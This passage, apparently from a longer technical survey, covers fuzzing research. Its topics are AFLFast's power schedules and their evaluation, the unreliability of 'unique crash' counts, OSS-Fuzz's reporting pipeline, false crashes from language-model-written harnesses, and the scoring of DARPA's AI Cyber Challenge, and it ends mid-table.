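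AFL made this worse by treating its saved inputs too evenly. Each time it picked an input, it made about as many mutated copies as it had the last time, often some 80,000, which took about a minute. That was far too many for an input on a path that many others already took, and sometimes too few for one on a rare path.

### Fuzzing as a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states at random, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Böhme and colleagues treat each path as a state. The probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that altering the saved input for path i produces an input that follows path j. On average, the fuzzer must make 1/pᵢⱼ altered copies of that input to get from i to j, or about a thousand copies if the chance is one in a thousand.

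An input's *energy* is the number of copies the fuzzer makes when that input's turn comes, and a *power schedule* is the rule that sets it. An ideal schedule would make 1/pᵢⱼ copies of each input, but nobody knows pᵢⱼ in advance.

The chain also has a long-run distribution, which gives the share of time a random walk would spend in each state. The path that rejects broken files has a large share, and the walk drifts there within a few steps even from a valid input. Böhme and colleagues conclude that the fuzzer should assign its energy to paths with a small share.

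The Markov chain model simplifies a good deal. For example, the chain changes every time the fuzzer discovers a new path. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, object that the chance of reaching new coverage depends on the growing queue, so coverage need not behave like a Markov chain. This is less of a problem for AFLFast because it never calculates the chain and only keeps two counts for each saved input.

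### The exponential schedule

AFLFast sets the energy p(i) of the input for path i by this formula:

p(i) = min( (α(i) / β) × 2ˢ⁽ⁱ⁾ / f(i), M )

- α(i) is AFL's own score for the input, which is higher if the input runs quickly, covers more code, or came late in the campaign.
- β is a constant greater than 1, which keeps the energy low at first.
- s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked this input from the queue.
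- f(i) is the number of inputs generated so far, from any source, that followed path i.
- M is an upper limit on the copies made in one turn, about 160,000 in AFL.

The energy doubles each time the fuzzer picks the input, and it shrinks as more inputs follow the same path. Suppose α(i)/β is 100 and the fuzzer has picked an input five times. The formula gives 100 × 32 / 10 = 320 copies if ten inputs have followed its path, and less than one if 10,000 have.

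AFLFast also changes the order of the queue. It prefers inputs that it has picked less often, and then those on paths that have received fewer inputs.

### The four-letter example

Böhme and colleagues illustrate the saving with a small program that reads four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". It checks one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it has five paths. The fuzzer alters an input by picking one of the four positions at random and replacing its character with a random one of 256. The chance of getting from a word that starts with "b" to one that starts with "ba" is therefore 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. Each of the other steps has the same chance.

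A fuzzer that makes 65,536 copies of every saved input will make 262,144 inputs before it crashes the program. On average, it needs only 1,024 inputs for each of the four steps, or 4,096 in total. Guessing all four characters at random would take about 4.3 billion tries.

This example uses a simpler relative of the formula above, the *cut-off exponential* schedule. It skips any input whose path has already received more inputs than average, and otherwise doubles the energy each time. The batches are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which add up to 1,023, about what one step needs on average. The fuzzer then starts again from 1 on the newly found input. About 37% of the time the first 1,023 copies will miss, and the next batch adds another 1,024.

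The schedule also has to take account of how many inputs already follow each path. If the fuzzer starts from the word "ball" and always makes 512 copies each turn, it crashes the program after 11 turns and 5,632 inputs, but 77% of those inputs don't begin with "ba".

The saving depends on the program checking one character at a time. If it compared all four at once, AFLFast would get stuck just as AFL does and need help like Driller's.

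### Results against AFL

The main experiment used six tools from GNU binutils, a collection of programs for inspecting and handling compiled code. Böhme and colleagues ran each fuzzer eight times on each tool, starting every run from an empty file. Each run lasted six hours, or 24 hours on `nm`.

Böhme and colleagues found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities in `nm`, all of medium severity, and three other bugs. Both AFL and AFLFast found six of the vulnerabilities. AFLFast took just over an hour on average to find each one, and AFL took nearly seven. The speed-up for individual vulnerabilities ranged from 3.8 to 14 times. AFL did not find the other three in any of its 24-hour runs, while AFLFast found them in four to five and a half hours on average. Because AFLFast alters inputs in the same ways as AFL, they expect that AFL would also find those three given more time.

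They also compared the schedules. Giving every input a small, constant energy found the most crashes in the first few hours, but after 24 hours the exponential and cut-off schedules had found about 50% more than the constant schedule or those with slower growth. Changing the queue order as well nearly doubled the number of crashes.

Codejitsu, a Cyber Grand Challenge team that collaborated with AFLFast's developers, tried AFL and AFLFast on 150 of the contest's programs. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run it found seven errors that AFL missed, but missed four that AFL found.

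The most striking result was the number of "unique crashes", AFL's term for crashes that took a new combination of jumps. After six hours, AFLFast had about ten times as many as AFL on `c++filt`, which turns compiler-generated C++ names back into readable ones, and about a hundred times as many on `nm`. But when the team sorted through more than 1,200 unique crashes from `nm` by hand, they found that all of them came from the same 12 flaws. That is about a hundred unique crashes per flaw, so the paper already contained a hint that the measure was unreliable.

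### Against KLEE

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) added a comparison with KLEE in a longer journal version, printed in 2019. They gave both tools an hour on each program, with the settings from the 2008 KLEE experiments. AFLFast can only generate a file, so they wrote a small program to turn each file into command-line options and input files.

KLEE was faster on six of the nine Coreutils bugs from the 2008 paper, and AFLFast was faster on three. Each tool failed to find one of the nine within the hour. Böhme and colleagues point out that the set favours KLEE, which had found all nine originally. AFLFast also found five bugs in the same version of Coreutils that KLEE did not.

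They then tested version 8.25, the newest at the time. AFLFast found eight unreported bugs, and KLEE found one of those eight. On average, AFLFast covered 82% of a program's lines and KLEE covered 78%. The gap was wider on larger programs, so across the lines of all programs combined, AFLFast covered 76% and KLEE covered 64%.

Böhme and colleagues attribute much of AFLFast's lead over KLEE in bugs found to sanitizers, which catch errors that are hard to express as constraints, and some of it to gaps in KLEE's models of the operating system. But KLEE easily worked out long options such as `--help`, which AFLFast could not guess. Böhme and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage results might have looked very different if most Coreutils options did not also have a two-character short form. The test was also short, at one hour, and AFLFast's own developers ran it.

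### Where the schedules are now

Michał Zalewski, AFL's main developer, read the 2016 paper and, from version 2.33b, cut the time AFL spends on each input by a factor of 20. AFL now used the small constant energy that had done well in the first few hours, which shrank AFLFast's lead. In ten 24-hour runs on LibXML2, a library for reading XML files, AFLFast took nine hours to find as many paths as the new AFL found in 24. On OpenSSL, it took 19.5 hours.

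AFL++ adopted AFLFast's schedules and modified them. According to AFL++'s *Changelog*, version 4.10c changed the default from the exponential schedule to the small constant one, which had become slightly better. Its developers still recommend both, and suggest giving different schedules to fuzzers that run in parallel. The exponential schedule seems to do poorly when it runs on several machines at once, because each fuzzer lacks accurate counts for the inputs it receives from the others. Researchers still test AFLFast itself, and *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) includes it among nine widely used fuzzers.

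### Thirty runs instead of one

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. More than half did not state the number of runs per fuzzer, which probably means one. Fifteen reported several runs, but 12 of these did not report how much the results varied, and none of the 32 used a statistical test to compare fuzzers.

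To find out whether this mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with AFLFast, which they chose because it was a recent advance with public code. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times on each program, for 24 hours a run. Both fuzzers were newer versions than those in the 2016 paper, and AFL had already adopted some of AFLFast's ideas, so this was not an exact replication.

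Single runs were a poor guide to which fuzzer found more crashes. On `nm`, one AFL run found just over 1,200 unique crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast.

Even a difference between medians can be due to chance. Klees and colleagues therefore used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two fuzzers were equally good. They treated a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The table gives the median number of unique crashes after 24 hours.

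| Program | Starting file | AFL | AFLFast | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nm` | empty | 448 | 1,239 | yes |
| `nm` | valid | 23 | 24 | no |
| `objdump` | empty | 6.5 | 29 | yes |
| `objdump` | valid | 5 | 6 | yes |
| `c++filt` | empty | 540.5 | 1,400 | yes |
| `c++filt` | valid | 572.5 | 1,364 | yes |
| FFmpeg | empty | 382.5 | 369.5 | no |
| FFmpeg | valid | 102 | 129 | yes |
| gif2png | empty | 39 | 51 | no |

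Tests on the binutils tools roughly reproduced the 2016 result when the fuzzers started from an empty file. But AFLFast's lead on `nm` disappeared when both fuzzers started from a small valid program. AFLFast also had no significant lead from an empty file on the video converter FFmpeg or the image converter gif2png, neither of which was in the 2016 paper.

The length of the run also affected which fuzzer found more crashes. When both fuzzers tested `nm` starting from three sample files, AFLFast had found a median of four crashes after six hours and AFL none. After 24 hours AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so six-hour and 24-hour runs would have led to opposite conclusions.

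### From 57,142 crashes to nine bugs

All these numbers are counts of unique crashes. To find out how many bugs caused them, Klees and colleagues used the history of `c++filt`, whose developers had since fixed most of the bugs in the version under test. They built 812 later versions, one for each change to the source code, and ran all 57,142 crashing inputs from both fuzzers on every version. If an input crashed the program before a change but not after it, they assigned the input to the bug that the change fixed.

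They compiled every version with sanitizers, so that a change would not count as a fix if the error remained but no longer caused a visible crash. They also read each change to make sure that it fixed only one bug, and split one large batch of changes into five.

All but about a hundred of the 57,142 inputs triggered one of nine bugs, an average of more than 6,000 unique crashes per bug. Three bugs accounted for 98% of the inputs, and one accounted for only two. No single run found all nine.

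AFLFast still found many more unique crashes than AFL on `c++filt`, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. It also found slightly more bugs per run, but that difference was just short of significance (p = 0.066). So AFLFast may well be somewhat better at finding bugs in this program, but the evidence is far weaker than the crash counts suggest. Klees and colleagues counted bugs this way for only one program, because tracing crashes back to fixes is a lot of work.

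They also tested *stack hashes*, a common method that groups crashes if their last few function calls match. Using the last three calls gave 595 groups for the nine bugs, which is much better than AFL's count but still 66 times the true number. About 16% of the groups also had the opposite problem, combining crashes from more than one bug. Suppose two faulty functions each corrupt a string and then pass it to the same printing function, which crashes. The last few calls can look identical, so a researcher who keeps one crash per group may throw away the only evidence of the second bug.

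### Why duplicates distort a count of true reports

None of those crashes was a false positive, since each input made the program fail. The count was misleading because the number of crashes per bug depends on how many execution paths reach the bug and how long the fuzzer stays near it. A bug in code that almost every input reaches can produce tens of thousands of unique crashes, while a bug in a rarely used feature can produce only two.

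The measure also seems biased towards AFLFast, because its schedule is designed to produce the new combinations of jumps that make a crash count as unique. AFLFast will therefore tend to score higher than AFL even when both have found the same bugs.

Duplicates can also distort a false discovery rate. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 correct reports of a single bug and 10 false ones. Its false discovery rate is about 1%. If the correct reports are merged into one, 10 of the remaining 11 are false, and the rate rises to 91%. The second figure is closer to what a maintainer cares about, because fixing the bug once resolves all 1,000 correct reports. OSS-Fuzz has to group crashes before reporting them for the same reason.

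AFL++ no longer uses the term. Since version 4.00c it has labelled this number "saved crashes".

### Whether practice improved

Klees and colleagues recommended running each fuzzer many times for at least 24 hours per run, comparing the results with a statistical test, using known bugs as the main measure, and trying several kinds of starting file, including an empty one. Three years later, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the evaluations it examined followed all the best practices, and none used 30 runs.

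*SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Practice had improved in some ways since the 2018 survey, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys chose their papers differently. The share of papers that didn't give the number of runs fell from more than half to 14%, and the share that used a statistical test rose from zero to 37%. But most papers still used no statistical test, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

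About 15% of the papers used the Mann–Whitney test with five runs or fewer, which is sometimes too few for the test to find any significant difference. With three runs of each fuzzer, there are only 20 ways to order the two sets of results. Even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, the p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so no difference, however large, can be significant at the usual 5% level.

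Researchers also kept using unique crashes to compare fuzzers. Schloegel and colleagues re-examined MemLock, a 2020 fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use, by tracing its crashes in three programs to their causes. MemLock had far more unique crashes than AFL, but it found three bugs and AFL found four. Counting paths is not much more reliable. The 2020 EcoFuzz paper reported that its fuzzer found more paths than its rivals, but in the new tests EcoFuzz covered less code than AFL and AFLFast in every comparison except one, where it was about level with AFLFast. This weakens the evidence that AFLFast beats the newer AFL, because that evidence is largely path counts.

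Many papers also report how many CVE numbers their bugs received, as a sign of practical value. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVE numbers from 35 papers. Maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, for instance because they were duplicates or not bugs, and most of the rest were not yet public. Six CVE numbers from the MemLock paper referred to a single bug, which the maintainers never acknowledged.

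Ten runs may still be too few. Liu and colleagues ran AFL++ 20 times on poppler, a PDF library, with the same settings for 23 hours each. Each run found between 1 and 13 distinct bug signatures. They suggest more than 20 runs of more than 12 hours. Comparing two fuzzers on ten programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each, takes 9,600 hours of processor time, or more than a year on a single core, which probably explains some of the shortcuts.

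## OSS-Fuzz: continuous fuzzing of open source software

A fuzzing experiment usually lasts about a day, but any later change to the software can introduce a new bug. *Continuous fuzzing* therefore tests each new version as well. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed, to provide continuous fuzzing free of charge to open source projects that are widely used or important to global computing infrastructure. The service runs several fuzzers, including AFL++ and libFuzzer, on ClusterFuzz, a system Google had built to fuzz its Chrome browser. ClusterFuzz also automates much of the triage.

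### One report from harness to disclosure

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) uses report number 20000 as an example. The report concerns binutils, the set of tools that AFLFast's developers fuzzed in their main experiment.

According to Google's *Architecture* page, the process starts when a maintainer or an outside volunteer writes one or more harnesses and instructions for building the project. The harness behind this report was `fuzz_disassemble`. Once Google accepts a project, OSS-Fuzz keeps building its latest source code with sanitizers, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes the resulting builds.

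In this case the sanitizer stopped the program because an unsigned integer exceeded its maximum and wrapped round to a small number. C allows this, but it is often a mistake, so the sanitizer has an optional check for it. What counts as a crash therefore depends partly on which checks the build includes.

ClusterFuzz normally ignores a crash if the input does not reliably reproduce it. This removes many reports caused by timing or by a machine that was short of memory. ClusterFuzz still reports a crash that appears very often. If it later finds an input that causes the crash every time, it files a new report and deletes the old one, as Google's *Fixing a bug* explains.

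ClusterFuzz then removes duplicates. It turns the stack trace of each crash into a signature, which Google calls the *crash state*, and does not file a new report if it has seen the bug before. The signature probably has the same weaknesses as the stack hashes that Klees and colleagues tested, which sometimes split one bug into several or merged two bugs into one.

ClusterFuzz also shrinks the input to the smallest one that still triggers the bug, and tests older versions of the program to find when the crash first appeared. Both steps make a true report quicker to understand, though neither removes any reports. The binutils crash first appeared between 17 and 19 December 2019, so the maintainers had only two days of changes to search.

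ClusterFuzz reported the binutils crash on 10 January 2020, and at first only members of the project could see the report. Once a day, ClusterFuzz reruns the input from every open report on the latest version. If the crash persists, the report stays open, even after an attempted fix. On 11 January the binutils crash no longer occurred, and ClusterFuzz marked the bug as fixed.

The report became public on 10 February. OSS-Fuzz publishes a report 30 days after the fix or 90 days after filing it, whichever comes first. Under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, maintainers can get up to 14 more days if they have scheduled a release with the fix. The private period lets them distribute the fix before attackers can read about the bug, and the deadline discourages them from leaving it unfixed.

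None of these steps checks whether the harness used the library correctly. A harness that misuses it can crash the same way every time, so ClusterFuzz reports the crash as if it were a bug in the library.

### Fifty thousand bugs

Chang, Arya and colleagues gave the first count in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), five months after launch, when the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day. The later totals come from successive versions of the project's home page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

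| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | 8,900 |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 13,000 |

The first row covers everything the service had found, while the later rows cover bugs that it "helped identify and fix". Some of the bugs recorded as fixed may have been false positives. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, point out that maintainers are supposed to mark a false positive as "won't fix" but do not always do so. If an unrelated change then makes the crash disappear, ClusterFuzz records a fix. They found some cases of this, but did not think it was common.

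Most of the bugs are also less serious than the word "vulnerability" suggests. Ding and Le Goues classified 23,907 reports on 316 projects from 2016 to 2020. About 52% were of kinds that mainly make a program hang, crash or run out of memory. Only 2% were writes past the end of a buffer, the kind most likely to let an attacker take control. Ding and Le Goues found CVE numbers for only 98 of the bugs, so counting CVEs would have missed nearly all of them.

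### How quickly maintainers respond

Ding and Le Goues found that fixed bugs took a median of 5.3 days from report to confirmed fix, and that 90% of them met the 90-day deadline. These figures exclude the 22% of bugs that were still unfixed, half of which had been open for more than 437 days. Maintainers fixed about 71% of all the bugs within 90 days.

About 13% of the reports were *flaky*, meaning that the input did not reliably cause the crash, and 86% of these were unfixed, compared with 12% of the other reports. Ding and Le Goues suspect that some flaky reports did not describe faults in the software. For example, a program might take too long because something it needed was temporarily unavailable. Their results support Google's decision to hold back most crashes that do not repeat.

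Maintainers fixed dangerous writes past the end of a buffer in a median of 2.8 days, and bugs that made programs run too long in a median of 10 days. *Fuzz blockers* are bugs that occur so often that the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind them. Maintainers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with 4 for other bugs, although fixing them would have let the fuzzer find more bugs.

Keller and colleagues studied a larger set of reports, up to March 2022, and found that the median time to fix was only two days and that developers dealt with 74.5% of the bugs within a week. They counted to the day a developer wrote the fix, whereas Ding and Le Goues counted to the day ClusterFuzz confirmed it.

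This is a much better response than Mayhem's crash reports got from Debian, which had fixed 22% of them about three years later, even though those reports also included inputs that reproduced the crash. One likely reason is that projects usually choose to join OSS-Fuzz, while Debian's maintainers had not asked for Mayhem's reports. Another is that OSS-Fuzz often reports a bug soon after a developer introduces it, while they still remember the change clearly.

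The bugs were often old. Keller and colleagues traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that the median bug was 324 days old when it was fixed. Of the bugs they could trace, 47% were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. Ding and Le Goues, by contrast, found a median of five days between the version in which a crash first appeared and the report. OSS-Fuzz seems to find new bugs quickly in code it already tests, but to find older bugs only once a harness reaches them.

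### Code that no harness reaches

In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub's Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities, several of them high-risk, in GStreamer, which many Linux desktops use to play audio and video. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing the project for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains why OSS-Fuzz missed these bugs. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and those for bzip2, a small compression library, covered 93% of its code.

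If a harness never calls the function that reads subtitles, for example, the fuzzer will not find a bug there however long it runs. GitHub does not report how many of the 29 vulnerabilities were in the uncovered 81%, so fuzzing may have missed some of them for other reasons. A separate study by Gao and colleagues, cited in research on Google's harness generator, found that limitations in existing harnesses caused most coverage gaps in OSS-Fuzz projects.

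Fuzzing can also miss vulnerable code in a project with a good coverage figure. Poppler, a PDF library, has 16 harnesses that cover about 60% of its code. A document viewer that uses Poppler also comes with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build of Poppler did not include DjVuLibre, and the GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when new vulnerabilities were found. GitHub attributes this to people's tendency to fuzz the code that reads files and neglect the code that writes them.

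Even full coverage would not guarantee finding every bug, because a line can fail for only one value, as the function `bad_abs` did for the most negative integer. According to GitHub, other bugs need larger inputs than a fuzzer normally tries, or more time than it allows for a run. One flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger.

Google pays up to $15,000 for adding a project with harnesses that cover half its code, but few people do this because it requires expertise. Harnesses also need maintenance. Nourry and colleagues found that 91,240 of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds (9.4%) had failed. If a project's build keeps failing, OSS-Fuzz cannot test its new code, but the maintainers may still believe that Google is protecting them.

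*Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) describes a system that reads the log of a failed build, proposes a repair and checks that the project builds again. Maintainers accepted 29 human-verified repairs across 28 projects between November 2025 and September 2026. Two-thirds fixed the OSS-Fuzz setup, and the rest fixed faults in the projects.

### Crashes that are the harness's fault

A harness can also reach plenty of code but call it incorrectly. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library for reading camera images. One of LibRaw's internal functions takes the address of a structure describing an image and uses the contents without checking them. The harness passed it the address of a block of up to 2,048 random bytes. If the block is smaller than the structure, the function reads past the end and the program crashes. Users of the library will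 never see this crash if all the LibRaw code that calls the function passes a proper structure.

Such a mistake can be hard to spot. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the video library libaom that chooses one of two image formats at random. Both formats store an image as one brightness layer and two colour layers. In the first, each colour layer has a quarter as many values as the brightness layer, while in the second all three layers are the same size. The harness always reserved memory for the first format. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it reserved 2,500 bytes for each colour layer, but the second format needs 10,000, so the library read past the end of the reserved memory.

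AddressSanitizer correctly reported an out-of-bounds read in libaom, several function calls below the harness. The crash happened every time the harness chose the second format and the image was large enough. A maintainer who looked only at the stack trace would probably suspect the library. The reproducer shows that the harness and the library crash together, but not which of them has the bug.

It is not always clear whether a crash is the fault of the library or the code calling it. C libraries often do not check what callers pass to them, and their documentation may leave out some of the rules. *MASFuzzer* (2026) describes a system that generates harnesses, and classifies 27 of its 43 distinct crashes as misuse of the library. Only 17 of the 27 broke a documented rule. In the other ten cases, a maintainer could reasonably decide to add a check to the library.

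People make these mistakes too. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, audited 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already using in 70 projects. They looked for four kinds of fault:

- errors in the harness's own code, such as data left over from the previous input;
- calls to the library in the wrong order or with invalid values;
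- calls to internal functions that skip the library's safety checks;
- a choice of functions where a memory error is unlikely or that never lead to the code under test.

They found 53 harness faults, and maintainers confirmed 45 of them. After the team repaired the harnesses, the fuzzers found two bugs in the libraries themselves that the faults had hidden, including an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old. So a bad harness can cause false negatives as well as false positives.

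### Harnesses written by language models

Since 2023, Google has used language models to write harnesses for code that OSS-Fuzz does not reach. *Leveling Up Fuzzing*, a Google blog post from November 2024, reports 26 new vulnerabilities found this way. Google's system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, picks a function with little or no coverage and has a model write a harness for it. After a short fuzzing run, other models examine the coverage and any crashes, and suggest changes to the harness. The cycle repeats until the system finds what it classifies as a real bug, coverage stops improving, or it reaches a limit.

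This approach is particularly likely to cause false crashes. The functions with the least coverage are often deep inside a program, where they receive data that other functions have already checked. A harness that calls such a function directly skips those checks.

Amusuo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, measured how often this happens. In 2025 they ran the system on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and making ten attempts at each function. The harnesses crashed 5,080 times, and the system's analysis attributed 3,583 of these crashes, or 71%, to the harness. Model fees came to less than a dollar per harness, so false crashes had become very cheap to produce, but a person still had to spend time checking each one.

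They tried two ways of reducing the number of false crashes. The first was to have a model study how the rest of the project calls a function, write down the rules for calling it, and give these to the model that writes the harness. For the LibRaw function, one rule was that the first argument must point to a valid image structure. The share of harnesses that obeyed all the rules rose from 39% to 63%, but the number of crashes fell by only about 5%, and 70% of the remaining crashes were false. In a sample of 20 crashes, 12 happened in a function other than the one the rules covered.

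In the second analysis, a model examined each crash that the first had attributed to the program and judged whether it could happen when the whole program ran normally. It dismissed 1,696 of 2,785 crashes, or 61%. If both analyses were right, nearly nine in ten of the original crashes were false positives.

However, the second analysis was often unreliable. Amusuo and colleagues read 20 of its explanations and judged half of them sound. In five, the model had not identified where the crash happened. They also ran the analysis three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same verdict every time for 68% of them. The verdict was "false" in 130 of these consistent cases and "real" in six. They take the consistency as some evidence of accuracy, but it seems weak, because a model that dismissed every crash would also be perfectly consistent and would miss every real bug.

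Some verdicts were inconsistent because what counts as a bug was unsettled. Several public functions could trigger the same crash, so one run of the analysis classified it as a real bug. Another run classified it as a false positive because the project itself always used those functions correctly. For a library, the first classification seems better, since other programs may call the functions incorrectly.

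Amusuo and colleagues suggest the stronger test of building the complete program and finding an external input that crashes it. That would produce a reproducer for the unmodified program, but it is much harder because external inputs rarely reach the inner functions, which is why the system fuzzes them directly.

Other researchers have tried to catch the mistake earlier or with better evidence. Lyu and colleagues' FuzzAgent inspects the values in memory at the moment of the crash and checks them against the library's rules. In the libaom case, this would mean comparing the actual image format with the size of each layer. If FuzzAgent attributes the crash to the harness, it repairs the harness and continues. Lyu and colleagues compared it with PromeFuzz, an earlier system in which a model judges crashes from the stack trace and summaries of the documentation. By their count, 0.32% of PromeFuzz's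 reports, or about one in 300, were real bugs.

Sheng and colleagues' system, QuartetFuzz, checks harnesses for the four kinds of fault before the main fuzzing run. A model looks for the rules that its own harness seems most likely to break and writes inputs to expose the mistakes. The system uses the harness only if it passes these tests.

The share of false crashes varies enormously between these studies, partly because the researchers counted at different stages.

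| Source | What the researchers counted | Total | Not bugs in the tested code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusuo and colleagues | all crashes, before the two new methods | 5,080 | 3,583 | 71% |
| *MASFuzzer* | distinct crashes | 43 | 27 | 63% |
| Lyu and colleagues | crashes that FuzzAgent judged to be real | 128 | 26 | 20% |
| Sheng and colleagues | reports sent to maintainers | 42 | 2 | 5% |

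The 5% is the most relevant figure for maintainers, who see only the reports a system sends them. It may be too low, because 11 of the 42 reports had been neither confirmed nor rejected. QuartetFuzz had also stopped 44 false crashes from its own harnesses before anyone reported them. Counting those would raise the share to about 53%, not far from the 63% for *MASFuzzer*. Harness writing may therefore have improved less than crash filtering.

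The programming language may matter too. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 crashes from generated harnesses, all genuine, though they came from only three bugs. Java does not normally let a program treat random bytes as an image structure, which rules out mistakes like the one in the LibRaw harness. But 14 crashes in two libraries are too few to show how large the difference is.

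Sheng and colleagues also asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects whether they would work with the team on AI-generated harnesses and bug reports. More than half never replied. Some of those who did were interested and others refused outright, and their main concern was false positives. Earlier automated tools had sent them many reports with convincing sanitizer output for faults that turned out to be in the harness.

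## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: language models scored on proven findings

Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the 2016 contest that Mayhem won. The competing systems again had to find and repair flaws without human help, but they could now query commercial language models and worked on the source code of real open source projects. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team contrasts these projects with the simplified programs of the 2016 contest, which ran on a contrived computer architecture.

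Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. In the semifinal of August 2024, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities, repaired 15, and found a real bug in the database SQLite3, according to DARPA (2024). The final began in June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours, and each team could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the final. They include members of three finalist teams, among them the winners, and staff of the company that organised the final, so they had excellent access to the data but also some stake in the result.

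The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects written in C or Java, including curl, systemd and the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 tasks, the system searched the whole project, and in the other 32 it looked only for flaws that a particular change had introduced or exposed.

### What counted as a finding

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness. To report one, a system had to submit a *proof of vulnerability*, made up of an input and the name of the harness to run it on. The organisers ran the input and rejected it if it did not reliably reproduce the crash. As in the qualifying round of the 2016 contest, the input only had to cause a crash.

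A crash also had to reveal a fault in the project, not just in the harness. Submitting a harness fault earned no points and carried no penalty.

The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in the code. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on past bugs, so that language models could not have learned the answers in training. Because the organisers knew what they had planted, they could count the flaws that every system missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software. The systems could also score by finding real flaws that the organisers did not know about.

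A patch had to build, pass the project's tests and stop every crashing input that the organisers or any team had submitted for that flaw. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could therefore fail on another team's input.

### Points and penalties

Systems could earn up to 2 points for a proof, 6 for a patch, 1 for judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct, and 7 for a *bundle*, which links a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw. An incorrect bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have gained. The value of a proof, patch or judgement fell steadily to half by the deadline.

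The organisers multiplied a system's total for each task by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together.

Suppose a system submits a correct proof halfway through the time allowed, which earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. With a quarter of the time left, it submits a working patch, which earns 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 points. It then bundles the two, which adds half their combined value, or 2.625 points. The three accurate submissions earn 7.875 points in total. The table shows how the score changes if the system also makes inaccurate submissions, such as patches that fix nothing.

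| Wrong submissions | r | Accuracy multiplier | Score for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.88 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.938 | 7.38 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 5.38 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.71 |

This scoring is lenient. Coverity found that users easily lose faith in a tool when 30% of its reports are wrong, but in this contest a 30% error rate lowered the score by less than 1%. In the example, a first wrong patch loses about 0.03 points, while a correct patch earns at least 3 even at the last moment, so a guess with a 2% chance of success is worth making. Three of the seven systems submitted patches for suspected flaws they could not trigger, though they limited the number and waited until later in each task.

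A second proof of the same flaw did not affect the score, but a redundant patch counted as inaccurate. A patch that built but failed the project's tests did not count either way, because developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results.

### The results of August 2025

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA had first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities, then corrected the total to 63.

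DARPA also counted 18 real vulnerabilities, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. The systems had patched 12 of the 25, and every team found at least one.

| Team (system) | Score | Spent on models | Spent on cloud computing | Proofs counted as wrong | Patches counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 0% | 16% |
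| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 10% | 21% |
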